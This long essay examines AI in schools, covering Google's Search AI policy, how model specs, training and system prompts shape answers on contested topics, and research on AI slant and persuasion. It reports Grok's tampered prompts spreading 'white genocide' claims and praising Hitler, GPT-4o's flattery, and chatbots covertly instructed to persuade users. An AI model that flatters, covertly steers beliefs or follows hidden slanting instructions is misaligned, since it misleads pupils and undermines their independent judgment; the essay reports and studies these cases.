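Google described the November policy as "more choice, not less", which is true compared with its earlier settings. Before November, as Torney complained, no parent, administrator or pupil could turn off the AI in Search. Now a school can at least turn all of it off. Phillips wrote that "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms", and a product that stays off until somebody asks for it fits that principle better than the August default did.

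Google also did part of what its critics had wanted. Common Sense Media had recommended turning AI Overviews and AI Mode off by default for schools. Google agreed to that default but kept the AI features bundled with the links, so the links will be off by default too.

Google also defends its AI on educational grounds. In July, replying to criticism from Common Sense Media, it told PBS News that AI in Search was "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn" (*Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children*). Guided Learning is meant to address the worry that pupils will just copy the answers.

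Google's remaining argument is that AI is now too deeply built into Search to be separated from it. Ross doubts this, because integration explains why Google wants to offer them together but doesn't prove an AI-free version is impossible. Google's own age rules support him. In August the company showed AI Overviews to under-18s with school accounts in only "some countries and territories", which implies that pupils elsewhere were getting results without them. Los Angeles has reportedly used another company's app to block the summaries, though it is unclear whether such blockers will keep working.

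A weaker version of the argument is easier to believe. Google would have to test and secure an AI-free Search for schools as an additional product, and that product might get worse as ordinary Search relied more on AI. José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, told Rogelberg that integrating AI was surely reducing Google's internal costs. But if cost is the obstacle, Google could charge for the separate version and let districts decide whether to buy it.

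### The monopoly objection

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer regulator, accused Google of "using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, made much the same charge. On this view, the bundle works because Google Search is so dominant, and a small search company that made the same demand would lose its schools.

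Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the policy a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". She pointed to its timing, two months after the country's two largest districts had restricted AI. The timing fits her reading, but Google may also have been retreating from an unpopular default. In *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*, Carrillo (2026) found that parents and educators also wondered about Google's motives. Ross argues that the pressure on schools deserves scrutiny whatever Google intended. That seems right, because Google's motives don't change a district's options.

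How much the pressure matters depends on what pupils get when their school gives in. Common Sense Media rated AI Overviews and AI Mode an "unacceptable risk", its worst rating. In its tests, the features completed all 180 homework assignments and failed in all five categories of severe harm, which included missing signs of suicide risk. Google dismissed the test questions as "ambiguous and contrived". That may be true of some of the safety questions, but pupils do use search engines for homework. The testers used consumer accounts rather than school ones, although The Next Web reports that Google confirmed the AI experience is the same for all users.

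The bundle also makes Google an author of what pupils read, as well as the company that ranks other people's pages. Its model writes the AI Overview, which is the first account of the Civil War that a pupil sees. The Next Web reports that a German court in April held Google liable for AI Overviews as its own statements.

Bundling could still backfire. Bowen said that many teachers are encouraged to use AI sparingly, for planning lessons and not for pupils' research. A school that follows this advice has little use for an AI search engine, and a district that has replaced Search may consider replacing other Google products.

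### One way of teaching for every classroom

Guided Learning will become the default chatbot in Google Classroom, according to *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026). Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told Meltzer that developers normally train models to "do the work for the user", but that pupils have to do the work themselves to learn.

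This only helps if pupils stay in the mode. When Common Sense Media tested Gemini for schools in January, it found Guided Learning promising, but pupils could switch back to the regular chatbot at any time and have it write the essay. Replacing open-ended chat in Search, as Ross describes, might stop pupils from doing the same there.

Even if Guided Learning works as intended, Google has made one choice about how to teach for everyone. Teachers disagree about when to explain and when to ask, and a good teacher may do both in the same lesson. A pupil who knows nothing about secession may need ten minutes of plain explanation before answering questions about it helps much. Estonia asked for a chatbot that responds with questions, but Google is introducing its version in Classroom worldwide, whether or not a country has asked for it.

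Questions can also frame a subject. If a pupil asks why the Civil War started, a tutor might reply "What reasons did the seceding states give for leaving?" or "Who held more power in 1860, the states or the federal government?" The first question leads quickly to the states' own declarations about slavery, and the second leads towards states' rights. Neither contains an opinion, so a pupil who follows either one may feel that they reached the conclusion entirely on their own.

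## How value choices enter a model's answers

A tutor that teaches by asking questions has to choose its questions, just as an ordinary chatbot has to choose its answers. Suppose the pupil who asked why the Civil War started then asks, "Should our town take down its statue of a Confederate general?" Historians can explain the war and say who paid for the statue and when it went up, but they can't settle whether it should stay, and Americans disagree about that.

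Companies influence the reply at six points.

| Point | What someone decides about the statue answer | Who can see the decision | What a school can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | How much the model learns from historians, newspapers or heritage groups | The developer's staff | Nothing |
| Feedback | Which of two draft answers counts as better | The developer's staff and the people it hires to compare answers | Nothing |
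| Behaviour specification | Whether the model gives a verdict, several views or neither | Anyone, if the company publishes it | Some defaults, through the system prompt |
| Rules for minors | Whether a younger pupil gets a different answer | Anyone, at least in outline | Usually only which accounts count as under 18 |
| System prompt | Tone, length, permitted topics and sometimes a point of view | Whoever wrote it, unless they publish it | The part the school writes, if the product allows one |
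| Search sources | Which pages the model reads before it answers | Pupils see the links but not the ranking | Often only whether search is on |

### Training data and feedback

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a large collection of text. What the model learns about Confederate statues therefore depends on who wrote about them. National newspapers covered these disputes heavily after the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, while residents who had walked past a statue for decades without minding it probably wrote little. The model can pick up this imbalance even if no one at the company has a view on statues. But the company does choose which websites to include and how often to repeat the ones it trusts.

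Next, the developer shows people pairs of answers, asks which they prefer, and trains the model to write more of what they liked. A common formula turns their preferences into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of answers A and B. Suppose answer A opens with the statue's origins under racial segregation and answer B with the case for keeping it. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the gap a − b is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

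Training pushes the model towards high scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. Ideally, training multiplies the odds of the model writing A rather than B by e^((a − b)/β), where a and b are the answers' scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If the model was equally likely to write either answer before training, it will then write A 60 percent of the time if β is 1, matching the share of raters who preferred A. If β is 0.1, it will write A about 98 percent of the time. Pupils can therefore end up almost always reading the answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred, because of a value of β that engineers probably chose for other reasons. Real training rewards many qualities at once, so the effect on any one topic follows this formula only roughly.

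Developers increasingly have another model compare answers using written principles. The results then depend less on human raters' tastes and more on how the principles are worded.

### What companies tell their models to do

A behaviour specification is a company's written description of how its model should act, and the company uses it to train the model. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the spec contains hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and a larger set of defaults that developers and users can override. The hard rules mostly concern serious harm. Objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can change.

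The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told the model to treat three kinds of question differently. On factual questions, it should stress the positions with the strongest evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, it should plainly say that they are wrong.

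Under these rules, the model should tell the pupil that slavery was wrong and central to the war, but not take a side on a statue of a man who fought for the slaveholding states. Many teachers would do the same. But a resident who thinks the statue celebrates slavery could fairly ask why the model condemns slavery and stays neutral on the statue. Whoever decides whether the model should take a side on the statue is making a value choice.

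OpenAI also asked the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Evidence doesn't settle the statue question, so the model has to rely mostly on how widely each view is accepted. That could differ greatly among historians, Americans as a whole and the people of the town.

The model can't avoid making value choices by refusing to answer. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising subject as an agenda of its own, because refusal favours the prevailing account. It told the model never to avoid a topic solely because the topic is sensitive.

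On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. A pupil who has mentioned a Confederate ancestor should therefore get the same balance of arguments as anyone else.

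The change may matter little for the statue. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Spec. OpenAI has also collected views from more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed some of the wording as a result, reasoning that "the defaults of a model are powerful". OpenAI consults more widely than most textbook publishers do, though no school board or ministry has a vote on the text.

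Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. On politics, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on every side. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Anthropic says this does not excuse false balance where the evidence is clear. If the pupil presses for a verdict on the statue, Claude may say that it has a view but decline to share it. By contrast, one of OpenAI's approved replies to a question about affirmative action begins by denying that the model has any opinion. The pupil would probably get much the same arguments from both models.

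Google has published shorter guidelines for its Gemini app, which call for balanced coverage of several points of view on contested subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. In 2024 Google also restricted Gemini's answers about elections and political figures and sent users to Google Search instead. By OpenAI's reasoning, that restriction was an agenda too. Google presumably judged that refusing to answer would do less harm than giving a wrong answer about a candidate.

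xAI has disclosed Grok's instructions more directly, by publishing its system prompts since May 2025. In July 2025 these told Grok to look for sources representing all parties, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Outsiders can read the exact words, which is more than most suppliers allow. But a page of instructions reveals little about what xAI rewarded in training.

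None of these documents guarantees how a model will answer. The Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models, and the company acknowledges that training can teach the wrong lesson or miss unusual cases. A school that reads the Spec learns what OpenAI intends, and can at least complain when the model behaves differently.

### Rules for minors

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists the subjects on which the model should take extra care: suicide and self-harm, sexual or romantic role-play, explicit material, drugs and other dangers, eating disorders and worries about appearance, and requests to keep risky behaviour secret. The list does not include politics, religion or history. The rest of the Spec still applies to teenagers, so a fifteen-year-old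 who asks about the statue should get roughly the same answer as an adult.

This choice is defensible because a special political rule for children would give the company more influence over them. But schools often handle contested subjects differently at different ages. A teacher may give thirteen-year-olds two short sources and seventeen-year-olds the whole dispute. The announcement leaves that judgment to the model or to whoever writes the system prompt.

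Safety rules can also indirectly affect how a model teaches history. An honest account of slavery includes whipping, rape and the sale of children. A model that takes extra care over graphic content might describe these vaguely to a fourteen-year-old, who might then think slavery was milder than it was. OpenAI doesn't ask for this vagueness, and it is unclear how often it happens.

The principles apply from age 13, while Google opened its Classroom tab to pupils of every age. Anthropic has limited its own Claude app to adults but lets other organisations build products for minors on its models, with added safeguards. The organisation that builds such a product takes on much of the responsibility for the answers it gives younger pupils.

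### System prompts and the Grok episodes

A school has the most control over a model's answers through the system prompt. If the product allows it, a district could tell the model to give the best argument on each side of a local dispute and then ask the pupil which evidence they find strongest. A learning company could also tell it to argue for one side. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec included an example in which a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction.

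A pupil who suspected that a developer's instructions were shaping the model's answers would have trouble finding out. OpenAI told the model to keep the full text of such instructions private by default, and to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. The model should not quietly apply an instruction in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has marked that instruction as confidential.

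OpenAI promises more for its own products. It has said it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in services such as ChatGPT. In October 2025 it also said that where people expect objectivity, particularly in the consumer version of ChatGPT, other companies' customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. A ChatGPT service that a ministry buys for its schools is OpenAI's own product but not a consumer one, so it is unclear how much of this protection pupils get.

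Changes to a model's instructions can take effect quickly, as they did three times at xAI in 2025. In one case, in February, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI removed the instruction.

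On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on Musk's social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI explained the next day that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

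Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The Associated Press recalled these posts when El Salvador announced its agreement. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that supplied instructions to the Grok account on X. It said the update had been active for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to say things as they are without fear of offending politically correct people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Its replies to extremist posts tended to be extremist too. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

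If that account is right, a few sentences were enough to change what a model said to a very large audience overnight, without retraining. But the explanation comes from the company at fault, and a model that starts praising Hitler when told to be blunt presumably already had some tendency in that direction.

Outsiders caught the July problem within hours because Grok was posting in public and the posts were outrageous. A school chatbot answers one child at a time. If an altered prompt moved the arguments for keeping the statue to second place and shortened them by a third, no pupil would have a reason to report it. But a school tutor doesn't normally take its tone from strangers' posts, so the July failure would be less likely there.

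### The pages a model reads first

When a product searches the web, the pages the model reads about the statue depend on the search ranking, the search terms the model chooses, and any instructions about which sources to trust.

In another case involving Grok, the company's owner became a source on a contested question, apparently without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction in the system prompt to do it. xAI then explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had reasoned that it was xAI's product and looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to tell Grok not to do this.

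A district's web filter gives little protection here. It stops a page from opening on the pupil's laptop, but the supplier's servers fetch the pages for the model, so a pupil may read a summary of a website the school has blocked. The links under the answer are still useful because a teacher can open them to see where a claim came from, which is impossible for something the model learned in training.

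### Same name, different model

A chatbot's name usually refers to a product, and the company can replace the model inside it at any time. It can also retrain the model and keep the model's name. The company may announce these changes or make them without an announcement that customers would notice, and pupils see the same logo and text box either way.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured such a change in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by putting the same questions from American opinion surveys to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version gave an opinion on 97.6 percent of them and the June version on 22.1 percent. A pupil who asked GPT-4 about the statue in spring could have got a verdict, while a classmate who asked in summer could have got a polite refusal. The result is more than three years old and concerns a model that schools no longer use, but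 it is still a clear demonstration because both versions were given the same questions.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and it became so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A flattering model is a poor debating partner for a pupil who has already made up their mind, and no school could have prevented the problem with a setting.

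Learning companies that rent a model can often choose a specific version and keep it until the developer retires it. Schools that use the developer's own chatbot generally get whatever version is current. Updates also fix errors and improve safety, so a school that could keep one version for a whole year might regret doing so.

### How much slant researchers have found

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers, which produced about 180,000 judgments. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left, and Democrats as well as Republicans saw the lean. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant and Google's the weakest. When the researchers told the models to be neutral,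 people found the answers less slanted and somewhat better. A school may therefore be able to reduce perceived slant by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

The study measures how answers look to American adults, not whether they are fair. If one side's position has less evidence behind it, an accurate answer may look slanted. Because Democrats and Republicans agreed, partisan irritation is an unlikely explanation, but a school can't tell from this agreement whether the answers were wrong.

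IssueBench, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests what models write when people ask for help with a text. The team combined 3,900 templates from real requests, such as a request for a blog post, with 212 political issues to make 2.49 million prompts. They then measured the stance of the resulting texts. Slant was common and very similar across models. On a subset of issues where the team could compare models with voters, all the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican opinion. This method resembles homework more than an opinion survey does, since pupils often ask chatbots to write something.

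The companies' own tests give more reassuring results. In October 2025 OpenAI reported a test of its models that used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically charged. It checked the answers for five faults, including personal political opinions, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias.

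That last figure is a poor guide to bias in a history lesson, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. An overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean bias in 10 percent of political answers if one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, and in 1 percent if one in 100 did. Pupils studying the Civil War surely ask contested questions more often than people looking for recipes.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether AI models treat opposing sides evenly. Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair set the same task for opposing sides, such as arguing for and against a policy, and the answers were graded on whether they were equally thorough and willing. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the sides evenly in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Meta's Llama 4 in 66. The main grader was one of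 Anthropic's own Claude models, which is a reason for caution, although two competitors' models scored higher than Claude.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Google's models did well and OpenAI's did less well in both the American survey and Anthropic's test. The results differ on how large the problem is, and the studies' methods explain much of that difference. A model can write equally good essays for and against removing the statue, which would earn the top score on Anthropic's test, and still lean towards removal when a pupil asks what should happen. Westwood and colleagues' method would detect that lean. The studies also covered different models, since Anthropic tested several that were released after the American survey.

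Newer models may do better. Alongside its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible, and reported that its models had come to follow the Spec more closely over time. It noted that a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by newer rules. A model that follows the Spec can still be slanted, because the Spec itself contains value choices.

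### Other languages and ready-made lessons

Nearly all of this evidence is in English and about American politics. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2024) asked models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, using the languages of the countries that claimed them. The same model could assign a territory to different countries depending on the language of the question. Pupils in two countries that claim the same territory could therefore each learn from one company's model that it belongs to their own country.

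Buyl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked models to describe thousands of political figures and rated how favourable the descriptions were. The ratings varied with the language of the prompt and the region where the developer was based. The most likely causes are the training text available in each language, developers' choices, and the laws developers work under. So when an American company's model scores well in English, a Latin American ministry has only weak evidence about what the model tells pupils in Spanish.

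Pupils may also meet a model's choices in a worksheet their teacher asked it to write. Torrey Trust, Robert Maloy and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst studied more than 300 civics lesson plans that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot produced for eighth-grade classes. About 90 percent of the activities called for lower-order thinking, such as recalling facts, and only 6 percent included multicultural content. A similar lesson on the statue might have pupils memorise the general's dates and never ask what Black residents thought when the town put it up. The researchers used fairly simple requests and models from 2024, so a teacher who asks for more today would probably get it.

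### Error, unequal treatment and emphasis

No answer is neutral. Even giving each side four sentences requires deciding that there are two sides and that they deserve equal space. This doesn't make measuring slant pointless, as is often argued, because a school can object to an answer on three grounds, and only one of them depends on what the school values.

An answer may contain a factual error. If the model's answer to the pupil is that the seceding states did not mention slavery in their declarations, it is wrong whatever the politics of the pupil or the town, and anyone can check by reading Mississippi's declaration.

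A model may treat comparable requests unequally. Suppose one pupil asks for a speech in favour of removing a statue and gets 400 lively words, while another asks for a speech in favour of keeping it and gets 150 words and a warning about hurtful views. Every sentence in both speeches may be true, but comparing them reveals the unequal treatment, which is slant in the strict sense. The hard part is agreeing on which requests are comparable. Most people would say the two speeches are, but few would say the same of essays for and against slavery, and a model that treated those alike would be failing in a different way.

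Lastly, answers can differ in what they emphasize, and more than one emphasis may be defensible. One reply about a Confederate statue might begin with its date, because many of these monuments went up decades after the war, when Southern states were taking away Black citizens' rights. Another might begin with the families who gave money to remember their dead. Both openings can be accurate, and each reply can go on to cover the other point. They may still lead readers to different conclusions, and more fact-checking won't settle which opening is better.

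OpenAI made a choice of this kind in its October 2025 Spec, which gives the example of a user asking whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI approved a warm reply that mentions the sacrifices behind the country's freedoms and rejected one that turns to the nation's failings and to marginalised communities. The approved reply is sensible for someone who wants reassurance, but some history teachers might well prefer the rejected one for their classes.

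These problems therefore need different remedies. A supplier should correct errors everywhere, and it has little excuse for unequal treatment once somebody has demonstrated it. A model's choice of emphasis may not need correcting. A school can reasonably ask for a different emphasis, but if the supplier makes that school's preference the default, every other school gets it too.

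## Whether a model's answers change what pupils believe

An AI model can put states' rights first in an answer about the Civil War without changing any reader's mind. No published experiment has measured whether the AI a school provides causes lasting changes in pupils' beliefs. Researchers have mostly tested AI's effect on adults in a single sitting, while economists have measured how compulsory lessons affected people's views years later. These results make an effect on pupils plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

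### Writing with a slanted assistant

The experiments most like homework involve writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 American adults write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggested text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

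In a survey straight afterwards, 45 percent of those who wrote with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, against 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far the other way. Each shift was about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), which researchers usually call small. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent found its suggestions unbalanced.

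The average session lasted about six minutes and the researchers didn't contact people again, so this early result can't show whether any change lasted. The assistant was also far more one-sided than an ordinary school chatbot, with 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested supporting the assigned side.

Several of the same researchers have since repeated the work with newer models. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, and slanted suggestions moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading a list of the same arguments had less effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested text.

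In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions on subjects such as the death penalty, then wrote about them weeks later. The researchers compared each person's earlier and later answers, and again people moved towards the AI's side. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant considered its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This team didn't check whether the changes lasted either.

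### Asking a slanted chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues randomly assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants asked it about unfamiliar subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. They also divided a city's budget among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, then discussed their choices with the chatbot and revised them.

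Democrats who used the conservative version of the model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Opinions on the unfamiliar subjects also shifted, though not in every group. The researchers measured all of these effects immediately afterward.

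The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version stressed citizens' safety and the liberal one stressed a more equitable society. This difference in emphasis was enough to move money between departments. On the subjects that liberals tend to support, even the neutral version moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, so a model instructed to be neutral can still influence people.

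The largest set of experiments comes from Britain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved average agreement by 11.8 points, and Grok 3 moved it by 9.1. These figures are average shifts on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

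A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the immediate persuasive effect. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A chatbot may therefore persuade more than a textbook paragraph with similar content, though a textbook has many more paragraphs.

In nearly all these conversations, the researchers had told the model to take a side, which a school's supplier normally doesn't do. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two situations by having American voters discuss policy issues with different models. Models told to argue for one side shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to models without such instructions. The researchers detected no persuasive effect from the models without instructions, and could rule out even the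 smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

This result eases the concern about the mild, unplanned slant that researchers have measured in ordinary models. It does much less to ease the concern that a supplier or government will deliberately steer a model, as someone at xAI briefly did with Grok in May 2025.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

People in these experiments discuss politics because a researcher pays them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried something closer to everyday life by building a chatbot service and having 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally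 into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If answers about a payment of $1,500 a month were votes, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

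The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention of it, although the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. The message also had little effect on people who received it, shifting their views by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, and the effect was no larger among people who were likely to receive it more often.

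School removes part of this bottleneck. An adult can go months without asking about basic income, but a history course makes every pupil study the Civil War, and a homework task may send them all to the chatbot in the same week. In a side test resembling this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that took either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. These results may be a better guide to assigned schoolwork than the 0.034 figure, although a pupil who only wants three causes of the war for a worksheet may engage less than these adults did.

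When the chatbot used covert persuasion, participants rated the service as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it. A company that sells to the public would worry about losing those users, but pupils can't easily stop using a chatbot their school has chosen.

### Warnings and prior knowledge

A short warning can help people resist a persuasive chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a model that tried to change their political opinions. Some of them first read that such models can sound confident, make mistakes and present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48 percent. In one of the two experiments, also telling some people which side the model would argue made no detectable difference.

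In the second of the newer writing experiments, warning people about the bias before they wrote, or straight afterwards, didn't reduce the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. The researchers list several possible explanations for the shift, including that people may start to regard an opinion as their own once they have put it into their own sentences. They designed neither experiment to test this. If this explanation is right, a warning label will protect pupils less when they write essays with AI than when they ask it questions and can argue with its claims.

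Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect people either. Fisher and colleagues gave some participants a slanted version, and about 54 percent of them recognised it as biased. Those who did changed their views about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI than most changed their views somewhat less in a few comparisons. But the groups were small, and people who know about AI probably differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that lessons about AI would help.

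There is little evidence that knowing about a subject helps people resist a model's influence. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the views of people who followed the news or took an interest in politics shifted as much as those of people who didn't, though neither measures knowledge directly. None of these studies included a group as new to its subject as a class learning about secession for the first time.

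### What school curricula have changed

School lessons can affect beliefs for years, but this is hard to prove because pupils who get a new curriculum may also grow up in a different place or time from those who don't. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new textbooks province by province, with the stated aim of shaping young people's views. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the staggered timing to separate the textbooks' effect from differences of place and time. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had studied the old curriculum and some the new.

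Their method compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that in one province 50 percent of the last year group with the old books trust government officials, and 58 percent of the first year group with the new books do. In another province, which kept the old books for both year groups, trust rises from 52 to 55 percent. With these invented figures, the estimated effect is:

(58 − 50) − (55 − 52) = 5 percentage points

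The subtraction removes permanent differences between the provinces and anything that affected a whole year group nationwide. It gives the wrong answer if something else happened in the first province just as the books arrived. Such a coincidence is less likely when many provinces switch in different years.

Cantoni and colleagues report that students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, were more sceptical of free markets and held different views on political participation and democracy. Evidence on behaviour was mixed. Students at one of China's most selective universities are unusually good at learning what examiners want, so some may have repeated the approved answers in the survey without believing them.

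Evolution teaching in the United States provides evidence from a very different political system. Some states expanded their coverage of evolution and others reduced it. *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (Arold, 2024) compares neighbouring year groups within the same state, before and after its science standards changed. Arold argues that the timing of these reforms depended on accidents such as election dates and board members' terms, so the reforms are unlikely to have simply followed a change in local opinion. He also checked for religious and political trends that might have produced the same pattern.

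Pupils who had more teaching on evolution knew more about it and were more likely to accept it as adults. A 2022 article in Education Next put the gap in acceptance between a state requiring comprehensive teaching and one requiring none at 33 percentage points. This compares two extremes, and many reforms were smaller. The teaching also slightly raised the share of people who went on to work in the life sciences. It did not make people less religious or change their political attitudes. By analogy, a model's account of the Civil War might change what a pupil thinks caused the war without affecting how that pupil later votes.

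Pupils spend far more time on a compulsory course than on occasional questions to a chatbot. Three one-hour lessons a week for 36 weeks come to 108 hours, as long as 720 of the nine-minute conversations in the British experiments. Pupils also have a teacher who returns to the subject and an exam that rewards them for remembering it. China changed its college entrance exams along with its textbooks. The curriculum studies show that schools can change beliefs for a long time, but we can't infer from them what a few chatbot replies do. The difference shrinks if the chatbot also drafts the worksheets, explains each chapter and comments on the essays, because its emphasis then becomes part of the curriculum.

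### How far children trust AI and check it

Children may react differently from the adults in the AI experiments. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues asked 43 children aged seven to nine and 60 adults to compare the lengths of lines, a task with an obvious right answer. When three small robots at the same table gave the same wrong answer, the adults ignored them. The children's accuracy fell from 87 to 75 percent, and 74 percent of their wrong answers matched the robots'. A child probably feels more pressure from robots at the same table than from text on a screen.

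In 2025 Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, meaning chatbots that people use for personal conversation. Half said they distrusted the companions' information and advice, and 23 percent trusted it completely or quite a bit. Those aged 13 and 14 trusted it more than older teenagers did. Pupils might trust a homework chatbot more than a companion, because it has the school's approval and usually gets their maths right.

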